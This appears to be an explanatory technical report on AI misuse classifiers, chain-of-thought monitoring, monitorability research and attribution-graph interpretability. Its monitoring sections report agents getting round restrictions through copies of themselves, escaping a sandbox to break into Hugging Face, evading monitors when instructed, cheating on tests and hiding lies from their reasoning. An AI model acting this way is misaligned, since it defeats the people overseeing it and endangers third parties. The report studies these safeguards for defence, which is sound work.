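*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the research, puts the added compute at roughly 1% when the system is applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This agrees only roughly with the estimate based on the 23.7% figure, because that figure applied to older classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The percentage also depends on the guarded model, since the same classifiers are a smaller share of the total when that model needs more compute. Opus is Anthropic's larger line of models,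 so the share may well be higher for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the production system guards.

The older generation of classifiers has two reported refusal rates, 0.38% and 0.073%. The 0.38% comes from testing the 2025 classifiers on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only 19 additional refusals. The 0.073% is the share of production traffic refused by the 2026 team's own version of the older design, which used different classifiers, broader rules and thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals compares the new system's 0.05% with the 0.38%. Compared with 0.073%, the drop is about a third. The production system also refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade, so the last round of efficiency gains did not lower the refusal rate.

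The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a check runs on real traffic and records its verdicts without acting on them.

A flag rate does not show how many flags were correct or how many harmful requests the system missed. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries that the system refused. There can't be more false alarms than flags, so if nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. But the share of correct flags could be anything from none to all of them. If 10 requests in a million were harmful, as in the invented example earlier, at most 10 of the 500 flags per million, or 2%, could be correct.

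### How much the attack tests show

Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the production system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, but no universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. The production system had the lowest vulnerability rate of the four systems.

With so few successes, however, chance could explain part of the difference. At the two-stage cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.74 vulnerabilities on average. If attempts succeed independently, the probability of finding one or none is

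e^−1.74 × (1 + 1.74) ≈ 48%

The tests therefore don't show that the production system is more robust than the cascade. At the last-generation system's rate, they would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so an improvement over the last generation is likely but not certain.

The tests also differed in ways that the calculation leaves out. For the last two systems, the researchers replaced half of the questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with marking schemes. Those changes should have improved the attacks, which counts in favour of the newer systems. However, experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a great deal of effort, so a low rate in a paid test does not guarantee that a system will withstand a determined expert.

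The results support the claim that Anthropic cut the cost by a factor of about 29 without any measurable loss of protection. Software faults can still undo this protection. In the 2025 tests, an error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI also screens traffic in two stages, but its first stage sorts by topic instead of looking for jailbreaks. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the version for cybersecurity. A fast classifier determines whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, the content goes to a safety reasoner similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open model for judging content against a written policy. The reasoner assigns the response to a risk category, if any applies, and this determines whether the user may see it. The categories range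 from educational work that someone could misuse to harmful actions such as stealing data.

OpenAI had already used this arrangement for biology with GPT-5. The biology monitor ran on all traffic to GPT-5's thinking models and scanned user messages, tool calls and final answers, according to *Exstill* (2026), a chip design paper that surveys such systems.

Recognising a topic is easier than recognising a harmful request, so the first stage can be small and still miss little. But it also has to escalate harmless requests on that topic, such as a student's biology homework. All traffic on the topic therefore reaches the second stage, unless the first stage misses some. For cybersecurity, that could be a large share of requests in a product that many programmers use. Each escalated case may also take more compute than in Anthropic's system, because OpenAI's second stage reasons before it decides.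 OpenAI's description of the monitor includes neither an escalation rate nor the amount of compute used, so the two systems can't be compared directly.

A flag doesn't always lead to an immediate block. With its earlier model GPT-5.3 Codex, OpenAI moved suspicious users to a less capable model. For GPT-5.4 it replaced this with asynchronous blocks on individual messages and measures against accounts. The blocks apply to customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, unless they have joined its access programme for security professionals. In other cases, OpenAI monitors usage and acts against malicious users afterwards. Enough flags on an account can also trigger further automated analysis and, in some cases, human review. Both companies use automatic checks to decide which cases deserve more resource-intensive review, but OpenAI also looks for patterns across an account's requests.

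### Changes in the newest models

OpenAI has since begun to use model internals as well. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company added activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. It does not say whether they run before, alongside or instead of the topic classifier, and it gives no accuracy or cost figures. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI also widened the context that its monitors use when checking high-risk users. It warned that the extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that classifiers still supplement the model's own refusals in production.

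Anthropic has since extended the probe to cyber misuse. The security company NeuralTrust reports that in Claude Opus 5, the probe screens activations across all traffic and sends flagged conversations to a language-model classifier. The policy permits users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, where such searches are more often used for attacks. Approved security professionals can have blocks lifted.

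Anthropic describes a safeguard on Claude Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. When triggered, the safeguard switches to an Opus model. OpenAI used a similar arrangement but dropped it after GPT-5.3 Codex. With such a fallback, a false alarm lowers the quality of the answer but doesn't block it, so a company can tolerate more false alarms.

OpenAI's safeguards still use a lot of compute overall, even with more efficient misuse classifiers. For Astra, the company added a separate system that monitors the model itself for unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this monitoring covers all external use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost".

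## Chain-of-thought monitors

The classifiers described so far mostly look for users who want help with something harmful. OpenAI separately monitors Astra for harm the model causes during ordinary work, such as deleting files without permission. The signs of such harm may be spread across a long session and only make sense together. A language model can often infer from the agent's chain of thought what the agent was trying to do when its actions alone leave that unclear.

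### How a monitor judges a session

The record of an agent's session, called a trajectory, contains the user's instructions, the agent's chain of thought, its tool calls, the tools' responses and the final answer. The monitor receives some or all of the trajectory as text, along with a description of the behaviour to look for, and returns a verdict.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent edits one of the program's tests. The edit could be a legitimate correction. But if the agent has just written that it can't find the bug and will make the test pass anyway, the monitor can recognise the edit as cheating.

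*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) compares monitors that read only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or the whole trajectory. OpenAI generally gives its own monitors the whole trajectory.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers in the company's current system. Activation probes screen the traffic first. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigative agent reconstructs the case. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, this agent can read the transcripts of earlier work and run code in an isolated environment. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) describes the last automated step, used for sensitive workloads, which compares the transcript with network records to determine whether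 to alert a person.

Severity determines how urgently people respond. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if everyone meets these limits, the agent could keep working for about an hour after the system first detects a problem.

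Most of this monitoring is asynchronous because an inline check would hold up the agent at every step. In a hypothetical session of 200 tool calls, a monitor that took 10 seconds to judge each one would add more than half an hour. A single call may also look harmless until later ones reveal its purpose. When OpenAI uses its coding agent, Codex, internally, and during its most advanced training runs, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up context space. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart.

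Inline checking is more practical when it covers only the riskiest actions. In Codex's "auto-review" mode, a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and can block a call or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI replayed sessions from a serious security incident in July 2026 and found that this check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session.

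### What determines the cost

The operation count from the first section gives a rough estimate of what a monitor costs. If the monitor has N parameters, reads T tokens and writes R tokens of its own, one check takes about 2N × (T + R) operations. The agent, with Nₐ parameters, has already spent about 2Nₐ × T on the same trajectory. With k separate checks, the monitor's cost relative to the agent's is therefore

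k × (N / Nₐ) × (1 + R / T)

A longer trajectory takes more compute to monitor, but the agent also uses more compute to produce it. A smaller monitor reduces monitoring compute relative to the agent's, so a monitor a tenth as large as the agent uses about a tenth as much. The monitor's own reasoning adds proportionally more when there is less to read. If a monitor as large as the agent writes 2,000 tokens before giving its verdict, it adds 2% to the compute needed to read a 100,000-token session but triples the compute needed for a 1,000-token exchange.

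A monitor that checks a session at ten evenly spaced points, rereading everything from the start each time, processes 5.5 times as many tokens as one that checks only at the end. Storing the monitor's intermediate results between checks avoids most of the repeated processing but takes up memory.

OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its monitoring added about 20% to the inference compute used by the monitored traffic, with large differences between workloads. By the formula above, a single monitor as large as the agent, reading every trajectory once, would add about 100%. OpenAI's estimate is lower, presumably because the probes settle most cases and the larger models read only a fraction of the traffic. Anthropic reports a much smaller overhead of roughly 1% for its misuse cascade, although the two figures concern different models and kinds of traffic.

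OpenAI doesn't rely entirely on the probes to choose what the reviewer reads. It also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes leave unflagged, because, as Diario TI reports, the company is still testing whether probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. If the probes flagged 10% of traffic, an invented share, the reviewer would read

0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14.5%

The random sample is useful for finding the probes' common mistakes, but less so for rare ones. A single missed case would have only a 5% chance of appearing in the sample. If the probes missed 20 serious cases, the chance that the sample contained at least one would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

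OpenAI sends internal Codex traffic and the most advanced training runs straight to the reviewer, a language model that reads the agent's work, without first screening them with the much cheaper probes. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity.

### Monitoring OpenAI's own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking monitored 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. That traffic came from employees using coding agents, so the figure doesn't measure what share of ordinary ChatGPT conversations a chain-of-thought monitor reads. Internal traffic is a natural place to start because the agents may have access to the company's own code and systems, and there are presumably far fewer sessions than in a public product.

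The monitor received everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought. More serious cases went to people within 30 minutes. The missing 0.1% came mainly from custom setups or software running on employees' own machines.

Several monitors, including some older models, checked each trajectory, partly because the newest model might conceal misbehaviour by the copies of itself that it monitored. OpenAI accepted that risk for its main monitor because the misbehaviour it mostly saw was excessive determination to complete the task, with no sign of longer-term plans. Anthropic uses monitors that are weaker than the models they monitor, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). A weaker model may be easier to trust, but in OpenAI's tests larger and more capable models generally made better monitors.

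The monitors caught agents calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. In another case, an automated loop asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent eventually began writing instructions apparently meant to make whoever was on the other end run a destructive command. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation. The company had found no real cases of sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance.

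OpenAI also reported that the monitors flagged every problem employees had raised independently, along with others no one had reported. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish the monitors' false negative rate, because employees can report only what they notice.

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research organisations, tested the system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July, according to Diario TI. That is a hundred times the gap OpenAI gave in March. Both figures could be correct because they cover different periods, but the difference is a good reason not to assume that coverage will stay at 99.9%. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults the two organisations found.

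Human review also seems to have changed. By October, alerts to human responders had been switched off for internal Codex traffic. Elsewhere, except in the most advanced training runs, they worked only during office hours.

### Measuring monitorability

Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's behaviour. A monitor can succeed only if the trajectory contains the relevant information and the monitor can understand it. In their example, a model reasons honestly in French, but its monitor can't understand French and so can't use the information.

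To measure monitorability, researchers need cases in which they already know the right answer. The study's 13 evaluations obtain such cases in different ways.

- **Intervention evaluations** change something in the prompt and test whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In one, the researchers give a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that a Stanford professor favours option D. In another, they tell the model that it won't be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge.
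- **Process evaluations** use problems with only a few possible solutions. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, given its lifetime and the distance it travels. Experts listed three valid routes to the answer, and the monitor looks for any of them in the reasoning of a model that solved the problem.
- **Outcome-property evaluations** use tasks where the result itself reveals what happened. If a programming task is impossible but the agent's solution passes all the tests, the agent must have cheated. The monitor then has to recognise this from the trajectory.

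The study scores monitors by multiplying two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it doesn't flag cases that lack it. A monitor that decides by tossing a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that flags everything scores 0, but the F1 score discussed earlier can give it 0.667.

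Unlike F1, this score doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is. The researchers needed that property to compare how easy it is to monitor models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, a high score doesn't guarantee useful alarms. A monitor with both rates at 99% scores 0.98, but nearly all its alarms would be false if serious misbehaviour were as rare as harmful requests in the earlier example.

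For interventions, the true positive rate needs an adjustment because a model may choose the hinted answer without using the hint. Guan and colleagues imagine a model that guesses at random among four options when it has no hint and so picks D 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the professor 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks D in 80% + 5% = 85% of cases. The researchers can observe the 85% and the 25%, but not the reason for any particular choice. They can be sure only that the hint accounts for at least

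(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 71%

of the D answers. A monitor gets full marks for sensitivity if it attributes at least that share of them to the hint, and a proportional score if it attributes fewer. This is lenient. In the example, the hint actually determined 94% of the D answers, so a monitor could miss a quarter of those cases and still get full marks.

The first version of this measure also scored monitors unfairly when an intervention had little or no effect. Random variation made about half of these interventions appear to work, and the monitor then lost points for failing to find an influence that wasn't there. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by using 60% of the samples to decide whether the effect is large enough to count and the rest to compute the score. With the correction, an apparent fall in monitorability during one training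 run turned out to be noise.

Other developers can now run most of the evaluations themselves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same metric and the corrected method to compare the Beam model with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model of similar size.

### What the study found

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did significantly better than those that read only actions and final answers, at every level of reasoning effort tested. Monitors that read everything generally did best. The models were also easier to monitor when they wrote longer chains of thought.

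The advantage varied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the hardest model tested to monitor from its chain of thought but relatively easy to monitor from its actions. OpenAI's models scored very low on one evaluation, which tests whether models change their moral judgements to please the user. All the monitors came from OpenAI, so OpenAI's models may have been easier for them to read than other models.

In the evaluations of actual misbehaviour, the monitors caught a large share of cases but also raised many false alarms. Some of these resulted from questionable labels, such as counting an agent as harmless because its attempt to sabotage a task failed. The researchers did not set their thresholds on ordinary traffic. They say that in their experience, false alarms from similar monitors have not been a big problem on internal Codex traffic, but they give no rate.

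A developer can make a model easier to monitor by using more compute. OpenAI trained a series of models, using up to about a hundred times as much compute for the largest as for the smallest, and compared them at equal ability. A smaller model that reasons at length can often match a larger one that reasons briefly, and the smaller model is easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of the work without writing it down.

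OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra compute needed to run a smaller model with longer reasoning and the small loss of ability compared with spending that compute on the larger model. In a hypothetical case, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches an answer in 2,000 tokens, and a smaller one with 25 billion needs 12,000 to reach the same answer. The smaller model uses 50% more compute, the user waits for six times as many tokens, and the monitor has six times as much reasoning to read. OpenAI trained each model in the series only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

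A developer can also obtain more reasoning by asking the agent, after it has finished, whether it did anything questionable. The monitor then reads the new chain of thought. This helped most when the agent had originally reasoned very little. Giving the monitor only the agent's answer helped less, because the models revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user. A company could ask such questions only in suspicious cases, which would avoid the extra computation on the rest of its traffic.

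### Whether the trace reflects the computation

Everything above depends on the chain of thought containing the reasons that actually shaped the agent's behaviour, though it doesn't have to contain all of them. Guan and colleagues point out that a model doing long multiplication can leave out that 2 × 2 = 4, because a monitor that also has this fact can still follow the calculation. The danger is that the model leaves out something the monitor can't supply.

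A model's reasoning is most likely to give no sign of misbehaviour when the model can misbehave without much thought. In one of the study's evaluations, the agent's tools fail and it has to admit that it couldn't do the task. Lying about this needs no elaborate plan, and the researchers found cases in which the reasoning gave no sign of the lie. In nearly all the other tests of misbehaviour, by contrast, the monitor's misses that they examined seemed to come from wrong labels.

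*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) presents evidence that harder tasks don't always force a model to write down what matters. The paper extends the intervention score to count only cases in which the model needs its chain of thought to reach the answer, and it still finds monitoring failures. This can happen because a model might have to write out a long calculation but still omit the consideration that led it to prefer one answer. Complex misbehaviour may still be easier to detect than simple lies.

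If developers reward a model during training for a chain of thought that looks harmless, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and still misbehave. OpenAI therefore has a policy against grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

In 2026 OpenAI discovered, using a new automated check, that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought in some training runs for several released models: GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear fall in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

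In one experiment, Guan and colleagues deliberately rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability fell sharply, mostly because it wrote much less, and it later filled its chain of thought with single meaningless words such as "Weasel". The researchers penalised a second model only for mentioning three topics, including cheating on tasks. Its monitorability score fell slightly in one of the 13 evaluations, and the average barely changed. Accidental grading that affects only a few topics could therefore do damage that doesn't show up in a broad average.

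Ordinary reinforcement learning caused no lasting decline in monitorability in the two large training runs the study examined, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose early in both runs and then stayed fairly steady, apart from a noticeable fall midway through the Codex run. The researchers cautioned that two runs are too few to show what will happen at larger scales.

### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

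In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Monitors with access to the full context did significantly worse on Astra at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning alone doesn't explain the decline. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that OpenAI's standard evaluations, which produced this result, include tests that give the model no reason to hide anything.

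Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information and has more control over what appears in its chain of thought. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had treated a lack of this control as a reason for confidence in monitoring. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text and suspects the risk may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning.

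OpenAI also says that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. The flag count alone can't show whether Astra behaves better or is harder to monitor. In a hypothetical case where both models misbehaved equally often, but the monitor caught 80% of Sol's cases and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would also receive half as many flags. Actions can still reveal misbehaviour when the reasoning doesn't, and OpenAI has other evidence that Astra respects security boundaries more reliably.

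Changes to model architecture could further reduce the role of the written trace. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes a token through the same layers more than once and so does more computation before writing anything. The experts interviewed in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models reasoned in a form people can't read. They were less worried that it made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

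OpenAI concluded from the Astra results that it needs ways to check models without relying on the chain of thought. One way is to study the models' activations, which has already revealed things that the written reasoning omitted.

### Extending coverage after the Hugging Face incident

While monitorability declined, OpenAI applied its monitors to much more traffic. In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not running misalignment monitors on that test because it had concentrated them on other workloads, such as its employees' coding agents.

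In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI set the goal of monitoring every workload in which a model has access to tools. It first required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol had access to tools. On 7 August, after finding that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. With the September release, it applied the same kind of monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools.

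By late October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning training run, every evaluation and every tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra. It was also monitoring all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports monitoring in "most internal and external deployment settings" for frontier models, including all internal deployments that use tools. By its own account, the company had therefore reached its goal for internal deployments by December, but it had not claimed to have done so for all external ones. Even if it monitored its newest models completely, it would still be unclear how much customer traffic on older models it monitors.

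OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the recorded activity from July. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. No one outside OpenAI has published a validation of this result. OpenAI also built the system after learning how the attack unfolded, so the replay is an easier test than a new incident would be.

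A real incident in September provides better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This allowed the team to investigate while the run was still in progress. However, this single success doesn't show how many incidents the system misses.

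OpenAI has since made it faster to stop a job once a person or an automated monitor decides to. In November it introduced Control Room, which checks whether each research job still has permission to generate text. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that Control Room can halt a job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Detection and review now account for nearly all of the delay. Control Room covers only research workloads because OpenAI already has other ways to shut down the models that serve customers.

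OpenAI also tracks the monitors' misalignment flags throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue a run, according to its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026). This makes it more important to know what the monitors miss. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR has agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company, focusing on its largest reinforcement learning run.

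## How an attribution graph is built and read

A chain-of-thought monitor depends on what the model writes down, and a probe finds only the property it was trained to find. Attribution graphs are meant to avoid both limits. A researcher can take a single prompt and trace the internal steps that led to the model's next token, without first guessing what the model is doing. Anthropic published the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model.

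### Replacing neurons with features

Besides attention, each layer of a language model contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token separately. Attention and the MLP each add their output to a running vector for the token, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

An MLP has thousands of neurons, simple units that each output one number. Tracing a computation from neuron to neuron rarely explains much, because each neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. A likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

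Researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. Its units, called features, far outnumber the MLPs' neurons, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given token. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas.

Anthropic uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

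a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and the encoder E(ℓ) converts it into one number per feature. JumpReLU sets every number below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged, which gives the feature activations a(ℓ). The decoders D convert these activations back into vectors, which add up to ŷ(ℓ), the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output y(ℓ).

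Training minimises the errors of these estimates plus a penalty for active features:

loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ × Σ tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over features. The vector dᵢ is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end, and the researchers choose λ and c. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

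The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its estimates have a normalised error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced all the MLPs of a small 18-layer research model with a transcoder, and the most likely next token stayed the same in about half of the cases. The test left out tokens that the original model predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so it was harder than one on ordinary text.

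### From one prompt to a graph

A replacement that changes half of the answers would be a poor guide to the original model, so the researchers correct it for the prompt they are studying. They run the original model on that prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from each earlier one. They also record the normalisation factors, which each layer uses to rescale the residual stream before reading it. In the replacement, they fix both at the recorded values and add the transcoder's errors back as constants. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model, but only for this prompt.

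The added errors appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node can influence later features, but it has no inputs, and a researcher can't tell what it represents. The other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens.

Fixing attention and normalisation makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear: if the first feature doubles, so does its contribution to the second. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

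A(s→t) = aₛ × Σ dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ→t) · eₜ

The sum runs over the layers from the source up to the one before the target. The vector dₛ(ℓ) is what the source writes at layer ℓ, and eₜ is the encoder vector the target reads with. The matrix J describes how a vector travels from source to target, either directly along the residual stream or through the fixed attention patterns.

The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold is applied. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature receives +3.0 from a "Dallas" feature, −0.5 from a feature for another state and +1.0 from an error node. The total of 3.5 is above the feature's threshold of 2, so the feature is active. Without the "Dallas" edge, the total would be 0.5 and the feature would stay at zero.

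Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software prunes the graph. It first takes the absolute values of the edges into each node and scales them to add up to 1. If one feature supplies 60% of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 50% of the output's, the path through both contributes 30%. Adding up the paths of every length gives each node's total influence. With N as the matrix of scaled edges and I as the identity matrix, this is

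N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

By default, the software keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

The cutoff is arbitrary, and it affects how much of the computation the graph explains. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the default cutoff of 80% gives a graph with 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from errors and deleted nodes. Raising the cutoff to 95% improves the score to 0.87 but leaves 236 nodes to interpret.

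### Reading the graph: Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that Dallas is in. Haiku correctly completes it with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The answer would be the same, and the model writes no chain of thought that could show which it did.

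The researcher opens the pruned graph in an interactive viewer and clicks on each feature in turn. The viewer shows the passages of text that activate the feature most, the tokens it makes more or less likely, and its strongest connections. The researcher uses this information to write a label. Features near the input often respond to particular words, and features near the output often promote particular words, so both are fairly easy to label. Those in between are more abstract and take longer.

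The researcher next groups features that play the same role. Several features in the Dallas graph relate to Texas, and one of them is active on text about the state's laws and government. The researcher has to judge that only their link to Texas matters for this prompt and put them all in one group, called a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step by clustering, but no method covered the range of groupings they needed.

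Labelling is also error-prone. In a study of addition, the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabelled some features when they relied on example texts alone. They had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, but it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expected such mistakes to be worse for features related to refusal, where no complete check exists.

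In the finished Dallas diagram, the "Dallas" group promotes the "Texas" group, and the word "capital" promotes a group that makes the model name a capital. The "Texas" group and the capital-naming group together promote "Austin". A direct connection also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step inference.

So far, this describes only the replacement. To test it, the researchers changed the features' activity in the original model:

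- **Suppressing "Dallas"** weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the group for naming a capital. The model now named the capitals of other states.
- **Suppressing "capital"** weakened the group for naming a capital and left "Texas" largely unchanged.
- **Suppressing the group for naming a capital** made the model continue with something other than a capital.
- **Replacing "Texas" with "California"** changed the answer to Sacramento. The researchers took the California features from a second graph, made from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas.

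Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. Suppressing "Dallas" is almost certain to weaken "Texas", because the experiment uses the same fixed weights from which the software computed that edge. The later effects, especially the change in the model's answer, are less certain in advance. The answer "Sacramento" is a specific prediction, and it would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised the sentence about Dallas.

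The interventions were also forceful. Researchers often have to push a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value before the output changes, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (*circuit-tracer*, 2025) repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values. Austin, originally the most likely answer, fell from 44% to 9%, and Sacramento became the most likely at 30%.

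### Three separate costs

The transcoder needs to be trained only once, however many graphs are built with it. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. They estimate 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, whose transcoder would have more features and be trained on more text.

The figures are high because a transcoder can be much larger than the model it imitates. Each feature has one encoder vector and, on average, decoder vectors for about half of the layers. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers, so a transcoder with 2 million features has about

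2,000,000 × (1 + 13) × 2,304 ≈ 65 billion parameters

The largest Haiku transcoder has 15 times as many features as Gemma 2 2B's, and Anthropic trained it on about 16 times as much text. If the compute per feature and token were the same, training would take about 50,000 H100 hours. Haiku is presumably the larger model, so the real figure is probably higher. But the researchers can use the trained transcoder on any number of prompts.

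Computing a graph takes little by comparison. The software runs one backward pass for each node it traces, working from that node towards the input, and gets all the incoming edges at once. A 50-token prompt with 100 active features per token has 5,000 features to trace. If each pass takes as much computation as reading the prompt, a model with 2 billion parameters needs about

5,000 × 50 × 4 billion = 10¹⁵ operations

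An H100 could do this in about two seconds at the efficiency assumed in the training estimates, although real software probably takes longer. Doubling the prompt doubles both the number of passes and the length of each, so the computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. For 5,000 tokens, the estimated time is about five and a half hours. For long prompts, the software can trace only the most influential features.

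Reading the graph takes the most human labour. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can find the main mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Testing that picture can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which summarises both papers, puts the total at a few hours of human effort even for prompts of only tens of words. Anthropic expected that both the method and the way people interpret its results would have to improve before it could handle reasoning thousands of words long.

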